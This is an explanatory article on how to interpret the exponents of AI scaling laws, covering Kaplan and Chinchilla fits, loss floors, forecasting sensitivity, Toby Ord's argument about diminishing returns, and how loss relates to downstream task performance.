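# How to read the exponents of AI scaling laws

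## What does the exponent of a scaling law measure?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, measure the error of each, and fit a curve to the results. For language models the curve is usually a power law, and its exponent determines how steeply the error falls as resources grow. In the simplest case, the exponent determines the percentage by which the error shrinks each time a resource doubles. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the core use of these laws as deciding how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data.

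Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats scaling laws as regularities within one controlled family of experiments, in which the architecture, data mixture and training method stay comparable from run to run. If one of these changes, the scaling curve may change too.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers score the model on text kept out of training by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The result is the loss, or average cross-entropy per token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3), or about 5%, for the correct token, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds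 to about 13.5%. Guessing uniformly among a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats.

The resources are the model's size, its training text and the arithmetic of training. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens (D) measure the text it trains on. Compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI study that set the pattern for later work, counted about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

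C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the same run takes about 1.4 petaFLOP-days.

A scaling ladder is the set of smaller runs used to fit a scaling law. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) list five rungs, from 186 million to 2.62 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The top rung used 250 times as much compute as the bottom one, or about eight doublings. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), ladders are attractive because researchers can study a model at small scale, with little compute, and extrapolate to large scale.

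### Why a power law is a straight line

The plainest scaling law for compute is

L = (k/C)^α

where L is the loss, α is the exponent and k is a constant in units of compute. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln L = α ln k − α ln C

Plotting ln L against ln C turns this equation into a straight line with slope −α. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that, conversely, a curve whose slope on logarithmic axes is constant over some interval must be a power law there. That is why scaling papers plot their results this way. If the points bend, the formula is wrong for that stretch.

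On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. The step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, because ln(2C) − ln C equals ln 2 for any C. Economists would call α an elasticity, meaning that 1% more compute lowers the loss by about α percent, or 0.05% when α is 0.05.

The slope does not depend on units. Converting nats to bits, or petaFLOP-days to FLOP, shifts the line up or sideways without changing its slope. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of models for pricing insurance, notes that its compute measure could be five times larger or smaller with no effect on the exponent. Counting conventions do change the slope when they alter the ratio of compute between small and large runs. Ferbach and colleagues fitted the plain power law to a single set of runs under three conventions for compute and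 got exponents of 0.043, 0.045 and 0.048. One reason is that some conventions count the embedding parameters, which translate between tokens and the model's internal vectors, and others leave them out. These parameters take up a bigger share of a small model than of a large one.

### The reduction per doubling

Put 2C in place of C in the formula and divide the new loss by the old:

L(2C) / L(C) = 2^(−α)

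Both k and C cancel. Every doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, at the bottom of the ladder and at the top.

Kaplan and colleagues' compute law has α = 0.050 and k = 3.1 × 10^8 petaFLOP-days. Under this law, doubling the compute from a thousandth of a petaFLOP-day lowers the loss from 3.75 nats to 3.63, and doubling it from one petaFLOP-day lowers the loss from 2.66 to 2.57. Both doublings cut the loss by 3.4%, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 0.13 nats to 0.09, even though the second doubling takes a thousand times as much compute.

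Multiplying α by 0.69 gives a quick estimate of the fraction of the loss that each doubling removes. This works for small α because 2^(−α) equals e^(−0.693α), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small. For α = 0.050, the estimate is 3.5% and the exact figure is 3.4%. The error grows with α. At α = 0.155, the estimate is 10.7% and the exact figure is 10.2%.

The table applies the exact formula to four exponents, the first three from Kaplan and colleagues. The last column uses Zhao and Ren's result that halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource.

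| Exponent α | Resource | Reduction per doubling | Reduction per tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | Compute | 3.4% | 10.9% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.076 | Parameters | 5.1% | 16.1% | about 9,100× |
| 0.095 | Data | 6.4% | 19.6% | about 1,500× |
| 0.155 | Compute, for the loss above a floor | 10.2% | 30.0% | about 88× |

The million in the top row is only what the formula gives. No real curve can follow L = (k/C)^α for ever, because the formula heads towards zero and nobody can predict human language perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, although they saw no levelling off in their data. Many later studies therefore fit L = E + A × C^(−α), where A is a constant and E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. The straight line on logarithmic axes is then the line of L − E, the reducible loss, and the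 percentages apply only to that remainder. The exponent in the fourth row belongs to this kind of fit and is close to the 0.154 that Ferbach and colleagues work out from the Chinchilla study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). Exponents from the two forms are not directly comparable, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

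### Where 0.050, 0.076 and 0.095 come from

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models, on WebText2, a collection of web pages whose links had earned at least three points from Reddit users. It contains 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million for testing. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embedding parameters, and the datasets ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

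They also varied the models' shape and found that it mattered little at a given size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The exponent implies that loss falls by 5.1% with each doubling of parameters, so a 3% difference is about what you would get from making the model one and a half times as large.

Each of the three exponents comes from a different experiment:

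- **Parameters, 0.076.** The models trained on the whole dataset until they had nearly stopped improving, so that size was the main thing holding them back. The authors' own reading is that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95.
- **Data, 0.095.** A single large model, with 36 layers and roughly 700 million parameters, trained on subsets of the text of various sizes. Each run ended when the loss on the test text stopped falling.
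- **Compute, 0.050.** For each compute budget the authors took the best model size, assuming plenty of data and an efficient batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between two updates of its parameters). The raw runs, all with the same batch size, gave 0.057. The authors recommend the corrected 0.050 for predictions.

The data exponent is probably the least secure of the three. The datasets span only ten doublings, compared with about 21 for the parameter counts and about 27 for the compute law. Fitting model size and data together in one formula left the parameter exponent at 0.076 but moved the data exponent from 0.095 to 0.103. That formula also fitted poorly at the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text allowed only 40 updates. A reader who wants a round number might take a 6 to 7% drop in loss per doubling of data.

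### Three exponents for three questions

These exponents apply to different situations, so ranking them does not show that data "scales better" than compute. The data exponent is for estimating what twice as much text would bring when the model is large and text is limited. The parameter exponent applies when text is abundant and the model is too small. The compute exponent applies when someone has a budget and can choose both model size and the amount of text. The insurance study likewise fits each resource separately.

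The compute exponent is the smallest for a reason that follows from C ≈ 6ND: doubling the model and the data together costs four times the compute. Suppose that the reducible loss is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as N^(−α_N) and one that shrinks as D^(−α_D). Halving the first takes 1/α_N doublings of parameters. Halving the second takes 1/α_D doublings of tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so its doublings add up, and the compute exponent α_C obeys

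1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D

*Small-Scale Experiments* gives the same relation in a different form. If the exponents for parameters and data are equal, the compute exponent is half of either. Kaplan and colleagues used a more elaborate version with terms for parameters, training steps and batch size. It predicted a compute exponent of 0.054, close to the 0.050 they measured.

A different kind of exponent describes how the best model size grows with compute, and it has been disputed far more than these three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems later work found in the 2020 estimates: the models were small, the parameter count left out embeddings, and every model had the same length of warmup, the opening phase of training in which the size of the updates gradually rises.

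The loss exponent for compute has held up better. Ferbach and colleagues collected published values and found that nearly all plain power-law fits are near 0.05: 0.048 for GPT-3 in 2020, 0.048 for a study of distributed training in 2025, and 0.051 to 0.056 for a comparison of ways to set up a network before training. The main exception is GPT-4, at 0.067. They had to read that value and several others off published graphs, so the second significant digit may be slightly off.

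This agreement arises partly because better training methods often change k, which moves the whole line down without changing its slope. Ferbach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues that compared optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. The standard optimizer needed 1.3 to 1.4 times as much compute as newer ones to reach the same loss, while the exponents stayed between 0.049 and 0.051. At α = 0.05, a 1.4-fold saving in compute lowers the loss by 1.7% at every scale.

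## What does a small difference in slope amount to after many doublings?

Kaplan and colleagues published three values for the exponent that links loss to compute: 0.050, 0.052 and 0.054. The choice among them hardly changes a forecast of the loss, since the lowest and highest forecasts are about 5% apart after twenty doublings of compute. But the estimated compute needed to halve the loss ranges from 376,000 to more than a million times the starting amount.

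The 0.050 is the direct fit. The other two values come from the authors' formula with terms for parameters (exponent α_N), training steps (α_S) and batch size (α_B):

α_C = 1 / (1/α_N + 1/α_S + 1/α_B)

The main text gives the result as 0.054, but an appendix gives 0.052, which is what the published inputs (0.077, 0.76 and 0.21) produce. Rounding in those inputs can't explain the difference, so it is unclear where 0.054 comes from.

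The 0.057 from the raw runs, which used fixed batches of about half a million tokens, does not belong in this comparison because it relates the loss to the compute those runs used, while the other three values relate it to the least compute that could have reached the same loss. By the paper's formula, a run with the fixed batch size used 2.4 times the minimum compute to reach 3.75 nats, but 1.2 times the minimum to reach 2.57 nats. Because this ratio falls as the runs get larger, the line is steeper. A reader who treated 0.057 as a fourth estimate would conclude that halving the loss takes only 191,000 times the compute.

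### Forecasting the loss

Suppose two forecasters agree that today's model has a loss of L₀ and disagree only about the exponent. One uses α₁ and the other uses a slightly larger α₂. After n doublings of compute they expect losses of

L₀ × 2^(−nα₁) and L₀ × 2^(−nα₂)

Dividing the second loss by the first gives 2^(−nΔα), where Δα is the difference between the exponents. The starting loss cancels, and the ratio depends only on Δα and the number of doublings, n. A gap of 0.004 has the same effect on the ratio whether the exponents are 0.050 and 0.054 or 0.150 and 0.154.

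The table applies this to the three estimates. Each loss is a fraction of the starting loss.

| Doublings | Compute | Loss at 0.050 | Loss at 0.052 | Loss at 0.054 | Gap between 0.050 and 0.054 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32× | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.829 | 1.4% |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 0.707 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 2.7% |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.473 | 5.4% |
| 30 | about 1 billion× | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.325 | 8.0% |

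The gap compounds slowly. The two outer forecasts would need 38 doublings, or nearly 300 billion times the compute, to differ by 10%. A forecaster who starts with a model whose loss is 2.66 nats and extrapolates to a thousand times the compute would predict 1.88 nats with one exponent and 1.83 with the other. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model differ by roughly 0.02 nats because of the random numbers used in training. The two forecasts differ by two or three times that amount.

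This calculation assumes that both forecasters start from the right loss, and it leaves out the statistical error in each slope.

### Forecasting the compute

A planner often wants the reverse: a target loss is given, and the question is how much compute will reach it. If the target is a fraction r of the present loss, then r = 2^(−nα), and solving for n gives

n = log₂(1/r) / α

For r = ½ the logarithm is 1, so halving the loss takes 1/α doublings, which is 20.0, 19.2 or 18.5 for the three estimates. These counts are close, but the differences grow when the planner converts doublings into an amount of compute by raising 2 to that power.

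| Target loss, as a fraction of today's | Compute at 0.050 | Compute at 0.052 | Compute at 0.054 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.2× | 7.6× | 7.0× | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 315× | 253× | 206× | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 1,050,000× | 615,000× | 376,000× | 2.8 |

The choice of exponent therefore matters fairly little when the target is modest. It changes the required scale-up by 17% for a 10% reduction in loss, but nearly triples it for a halving.

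Taking logarithms of the scaling law turns an error of δ in ln L into an error of δ/α in ln C, which is 20 times larger when α = 0.05. A loss forecast that is 1% too high therefore makes the estimate of the compute needed 22% too high (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). A 5% error makes it too high by a factor of 2.65. Even the random variation of 0.02 nats, at a loss of about 3 nats, is equivalent to changing the compute by about 14%.

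A graph with logarithmic axes shows why. A line with a slope of −0.05 falls one unit for every twenty it runs to the right, so it is almost flat. Two almost flat lines can be close together vertically and still be far apart horizontally. At twenty doublings, the line for 0.054 is 5.4% below the line for 0.050. It reached half the starting loss one and a half doublings before the line for 0.050 did, which is the factor of 2.8 in the table.

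A laboratory that has decided how much compute to use can therefore predict the resulting loss quite well. The same fit is much less reliable for estimating how much compute a promised loss will require, particularly if the target is far away.

Researchers do use scaling laws in this second way. *Predict before you train*, a 2026 study of scaling laws for particle physics, links compute to pretraining loss, and pretraining loss to how well a model rejects background events after further training. It measures the second link over 141 pretrained models for each of two tasks, averaging the results of five rounds of further training per model. It suggests working backwards from a target for physics performance to a compute budget. If the loss curve is shallow, any error in converting the physics target into a loss would be larger in the compute budget by a factor of 1/α.

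### From doublings to years

If training compute grows by the same factor every year, it doubles at regular intervals. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. That is 2.3 doublings a year, or one every 5.2 months.

At that pace, halving the loss takes 8.6 years with an exponent of 0.050 (twenty doublings) and 8.0 years with an exponent of 0.054 (18.5 doublings). Raising the exponent by 0.004 therefore shortens the time by a little under eight months, and raising it by 0.002, from 0.050 to 0.052, shortens it by four.

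This is a milder result than the factor of 2.8, because time depends on the number of doublings and each doubling takes little time under exponential growth. An error in the exponent therefore matters less for forecasting dates than for deciding how many chips to buy.

The growth rate matters more here than the exponent. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 10 years at the bottom of that range and 7.7 years at the top, a difference of more than two years. The 0.004 gap between exponents changes the time by only nine months at the bottom of the range and seven months at the top.

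The pace may also not last. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, and that this growth could slow once they hold a much larger share of that total. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, halving the loss would take 15 years, and the gap of 0.004 would amount to just over 13 months.

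### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a bleaker conclusion from the same exponent. He accepts that the scaling laws are smooth and long-lasting but argues that they describe poor scaling.

His case begins with how Kaplan and colleagues' graphs look. The axes were stretched to fit the data, so the lines run from corner to corner and look steep whatever the actual rate of improvement. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.

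Ord then defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss counts as doubling the accuracy. With an exponent of 0.050, accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The power is about 11 for data and about 13 for parameters. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but in practice those powers are rarely above 3.

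He also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. People noticed the improvement each time, but in most areas of life they would expect a 70-fold increase in resources to make a noticeable difference. With an exponent of 0.050, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by 19%.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord says that developers have halved the loss once, that a second halving would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that a third is probably out of reach. His arithmetic is correct for the law he uses. If anything, a million is too low, because if the loss has a floor above half its present value, no amount of compute could halve it.

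The meaning of the 20th power is less clear, because it depends on using the reciprocal of the loss as the measure of quality. We could just as well use the typical probability the model gives the correct next token, e^(−L). When the loss falls from 6 nats to 3, this probability rises from 0.25% to 5%. By this measure, the same millionfold increase in compute makes the model twenty times better instead of twice as good. The next halving, from 3 nats to 1.5, raises the probability from 5% to 22%, or four and a half times. The law gives no reason to prefer either measure, and neither shows how useful the model is.

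A second weakness is that the exponent does not reflect algorithmic progress. Ord points out that, on Epoch AI's estimates, better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of 3 each year, but that this changes only the constant in the law, not the exponent. That is true, and it matters for whether returns diminish, but it matters less for when a given loss will arrive. In the estimates he cites, compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, so twenty doublings would take 10 years from that growth alone. With the algorithmic gains included, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 each year, and the same twenty doublings take 5.6 years. Lu (2026) builds an argument on this distinction in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treating the compute in a scaling law as an abstract quantity of work, so that the practical burden depends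 on both the exponent and how efficiently physical systems deliver that work.

Spending also grows more slowly than compute, because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, while compute rises by a factor of 5. At those rates, compute grows a million-fold in 8.6 years, and spending grows about 49,000-fold. That is much less than a million-fold, but it hardly refutes Ord.

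He does not claim that scaling was a mistake. There was plenty of room to spend more when the laws appeared, and the possible benefits were large enough to justify very high costs. He also accepts that financial returns and other real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures.

People disagree about how much more valuable a model becomes as its capabilities improve. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Ben West raised a post by OpenAI with graphs showing that the company's compute and revenue had both been tripling every year. West took OpenAI to be arguing that the economics work out because the value delivered grows exponentially along with costs. He asked whether there was any evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

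Ord thought the numbers were probably real, but he did not believe that compute had caused the revenue. If it had, revenue would be proportional to compute, a power law with an exponent of almost exactly 1.0. He found it implausible that something as messy as revenue would stay so close to that exponent, especially while the industry was changing how it used compute. With a slope of 0.05, it would also mean that a 1% fall in loss raises revenue by about 22%. Ord thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute a company can afford, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

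Ord's objection is persuasive, since two quantities that both triple each year will always be correlated, whichever one drives the other. But it only removes one piece of evidence for high returns and does not show that the returns are low.

### What a lower loss does for tasks

Kaplan and colleagues anticipated part of the reply to Ord. They suggested that a smooth fall in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, just as an economy's steady growth can hide the particular inventions behind it. They could only raise the possibility at the time, but later researchers measured how loss relates to task performance.

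Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text. The models ranged from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The authors then plotted each model's loss against its average error on 17 tasks, such as answering questions and completing sentences. They fitted

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

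where Err is the share of answers the model gets wrong and ε, k and γ are constants estimated from the data. When the loss is high, the last term is close to zero and the error stays near ε. As the loss falls, each further nat removes more error than the one before. This is the property that the reply to Ord needs.

In a simple special case from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), ε and k are both 1 and γ is the length of the answer. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of ℓ tokens with no mistakes. If it gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L), it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−ℓL). Multiplying the loss by r therefore raises the success rate to the power r. Halving the loss takes the square root of the success rate, so 1% becomes 10%.

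The table shows this for an exponent of 0.050, assuming the loss on the answer's tokens follows the same law as the loss on ordinary text.

| Success rate today | After 1 doubling | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 19.6% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 51.2% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 94.9% |

On a hard task, halving the loss raises the success rate tenfold, for example from 1% to 10%. This could be valuable where answers are easy to check, because the model would need about a tenth as many attempts to succeed.

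But the bottom row supports Ord. Once a model makes few mistakes, its error is roughly ℓ × L, so the error falls in proportion to the loss. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes a million times the compute, as he says. The gains are also slow in absolute terms throughout the table. In this special case, one doubling of compute adds at most about 1.3 percentage points to the success rate, and the gain is largest when the model is right 37% of the time. Defending scaling on these grounds requires arguing either that small gains in reliability are very valuable or that the loss on the relevant tokens falls faster than the loss on text in general, both of which seem possible.

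*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a formula of this shape directly to compute. It models the negative logarithm of the pass rate (the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem) as a power law in compute plus a floor. The floor shrinks as k grows and disappears at around 300 attempts in a version that separates parameters from tokens. That version fits more tightly than the one based on compute alone, but its errors are comparatively large for the model with the most compute, which matters most for forecasting.

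Gadre and colleagues' relation predicted average error well. They fitted it to six small models and applied it to a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training text. When they left the largest of the six models out of the fit, the 0.05% miss grew to 10.6%. Predicting only the loss took about a tenth as much compute.

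Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, the predicted error was off by 26% with one training dataset and by about 80% with the other two. The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection from a set of 46. To measure signal instead of noise, the paper kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance.

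Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. A jump is still an improvement, and perhaps a valuable one, but nobody could have predicted its timing from the loss.

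Lourie and colleagues also found that the conclusions depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code. Results on Commonsense QA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one research group's models but rose and fell in another's, even though the groups used some of the same training text. The groups used different model designs and offered different numbers of answer choices.

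## Why can two exponents for the same models differ threefold?

Ferbach and colleagues give two compute exponents for the runs behind Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The exponent is about 0.05 in a formula without a floor and 0.154 in a formula with one. The smaller number is the slope of the total loss, like the 0.050 of Kaplan and colleagues, and the larger is the slope of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Compute can remove only the reducible part, so each doubling of compute cuts that part by a larger percentage than it cuts the total.

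### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

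Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 1.69 (88%) is the floor, 0.09 comes from limited size and 0.14 comes from limited data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the losses from the colours of a published graph, then fitted the same formula to 240 of the runs. Their parameters differ from the original ones, largely because the original fitting program stopped too early.

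| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.155 |
| Refit (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.178 |

The 2022 paper prints rounded values, and Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise ones in comments in its source file. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data penalty by about 13%, which adds 0.04 nats to the predicted loss.

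### From two exponents to one

The last column of the table uses the earlier rule for combining the exponents for parameters and data. That rule took for granted that the two penalties halve together, which is true when every budget has the best split. To see why, suppose the compute budget is fixed, so that N × D = C/6. Increasing N by 1% then means cutting D by 1%. The larger model lowers the size penalty by α percent, and the smaller dataset raises the data penalty by β percent. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out:

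α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Raising this N to the power −α gives C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and raising this D to the power −β gives exactly the same thing. Both penalties therefore shrink at the same rate, and the compute-optimal loss is

L = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where K is a constant. For the original fit, γ = 0.3392 × 0.2849 / 0.6241 = 0.155. The rounded values of α and β give the 0.154 that Ferbach and colleagues quote.

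This exponent applies only if every model has the best split between parameters and tokens. If a developer keeps the model at 70 billion parameters and adds only data, the exponent is β, and the loss approaches E + A/N^α, or 1.78 nats in the original fit. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compares optimizers by this floor for a fixed model size, which is higher than E, so its floors and exponents don't measure the same things as E and γ.

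The formula also assumes that the benefit of more parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on a grid of 404 runs and found that it does, slightly. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains added up to. The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but off by several percent at the corners, where a model had far too little or far too much data for its size. They proposed

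L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. The best split has the same algebraic form as before, but the reducible loss now falls with an exponent of k × αβ/(α+β). Anyone who takes α and β from a fit of this kind and leaves out k will get the wrong compute exponent.

### The slope of the total loss

To compare a law that has a floor with one that doesn't, we need the slope of the total loss under both. For a pure power law this is simply the exponent. For a law with a floor, differentiating L = E + K × C^(−γ) gives dL/dC = −γ(L − E)/C. Multiplying by C/L and dropping the minus sign gives the local slope, the percentage by which the total loss falls when compute rises by 1%:

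local slope = γ × (L − E)/L

The fraction (L − E)/L is the reducible share of the loss. It is near 1 for a very poor model and falls towards zero as the loss approaches the floor, so the curve steadily flattens on logarithmic axes. In the original Chinchilla fit, the reducible share is 32% when the loss is 2.50 nats, and the local slope there is 0.155 × 0.32 = 0.05. A compute-optimal model reaches that loss at about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

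The next table applies this to both fits.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original fit | Local slope, original fit | Loss, refit | Local slope, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 3.02 | 0.068 | 3.03 | 0.071 |
| 6 × 10^19 | 2.62 | 0.055 | 2.62 | 0.055 |
| 6 × 10^20 | 2.34 | 0.043 | 2.35 | 0.041 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 2.15 | 0.033 | 2.17 | 0.029 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 1.85 | 0.013 | 1.92 | 0.010 |

In one of their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Over that range, the loss predicted by the original fit falls from 3.02 to 2.20 nats. A straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.051, so the floor alone can account for the whole threefold gap.

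Outside that range, the two descriptions give increasingly different predictions. Starting from 2.50 nats, where both have a slope of 0.05, a pure power law predicts 1.77 nats after ten doublings of compute. The original fit predicts 1.97, which is 11% higher. Over the same ten doublings, switching between Kaplan and colleagues' exponents of 0.050 and 0.054 changes the forecast by only 2.7%, so whether the formula has a floor matters much more than which of those exponents it uses.

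Halving the loss from 2.50 nats takes about a million times the compute under the pure power law. It is impossible under the original fit, because 1.25 nats is below the floor of 1.69. Under that fit, only a model with a loss above 3.39 nats, twice the floor, could halve it. Compute-optimal models get below 3.39 nats at about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, a seventieth of a petaFLOP-day.

Subtracting the 1.69 floor from a loss in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper would be a mistake, although their text must have some floor of its own. They trained on different text, and they note that the constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and on how the software divides text into tokens. A floor in nats per token depends on both too.

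### A steeper exponent with a higher forecast

The refit predicts higher losses for large models, even though its exponent is larger (0.178, compared with 0.155).

At 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the refit predicts a loss of 2.17 nats and the original fit predicts 2.15. With a thousand times more compute, the refit predicts 1.92 and the original 1.85. The gap grows from 0.02 nats to 0.07, and the refit, which has the larger exponent, predicts the higher loss at both scales.

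This happens because the refit also has a higher floor. At 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the refit's loss is 0.35 nats above its floor, and the thousandfold increase in compute removes 71% of that, or 0.25 nats. The original fit's loss is 0.46 nats above its floor, so the same increase gives a larger drop of 0.30 nats even though it removes only 66% of the gap. The exponent determines the percentage removed, but the reduction in nats also depends on the floor. With enough compute, the fit with the lower floor predicts the lower loss. The refit's loss can never go below 1.82 nats, and the original fit's loss falls below that level at about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

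Comparing the local slopes of the two fits avoids the paradox. The slopes agree at 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and from 6 × 10^20 FLOP onwards the refit is flatter.

A forecast therefore has to take its exponent and floor from the same fit. Suppose a reader starts at a loss of 2.15 nats and combines the original fit's floor of 1.69 with the more recent exponent of 0.178. The forecast for 6 × 10^24 FLOP is then 1.83 nats, lower than either fit predicts.

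### Leaving out the floor, or assuming one

We can also use the local slope to estimate how much an exponent shrinks when a researcher leaves out the floor, E. It shrinks by a factor of roughly L/(L − E), averaged over the runs, which is more than two when the floor makes up more than half the loss, L.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that fitting loss without a floor can understate the exponent more than twofold. Its example is a set of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Adding a floor to the fit of loss against model size nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. That increase is slightly less than the warning describes, but the difference for the Chinchilla runs is well over twofold. For GPT-4, Ferbach and colleagues got an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one, which is 1.8 times as large, and the fit with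 the floor was far tighter.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out that subtracting a floor first and then drawing a straight line through what is left requires a very accurate value for the floor, especially at the largest scales. The reducible loss, L − E, is small there, so a small error in E is a large proportion of it. Under the original Chinchilla fit, the reducible loss at 6 × 10^24 FLOP is 0.16 nats, and an error of 0.05 nats in the floor would change it by almost a third. Researchers usually can't know the floor that accurately until they have fitted the whole curve.

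Ferbach and colleagues tested how the exponent α depends on the floor E in their own runs. They fitted L = E + A × C^(−α) to models trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer, and repeated the fit with different upper limits on E.

| Highest floor allowed (nats) | Fitted floor | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | 0.372 | 0.055 |
| 2.00 | 0.885 | 0.068 |
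| 95% of the lowest loss observed | 1.046 | 0.074 |

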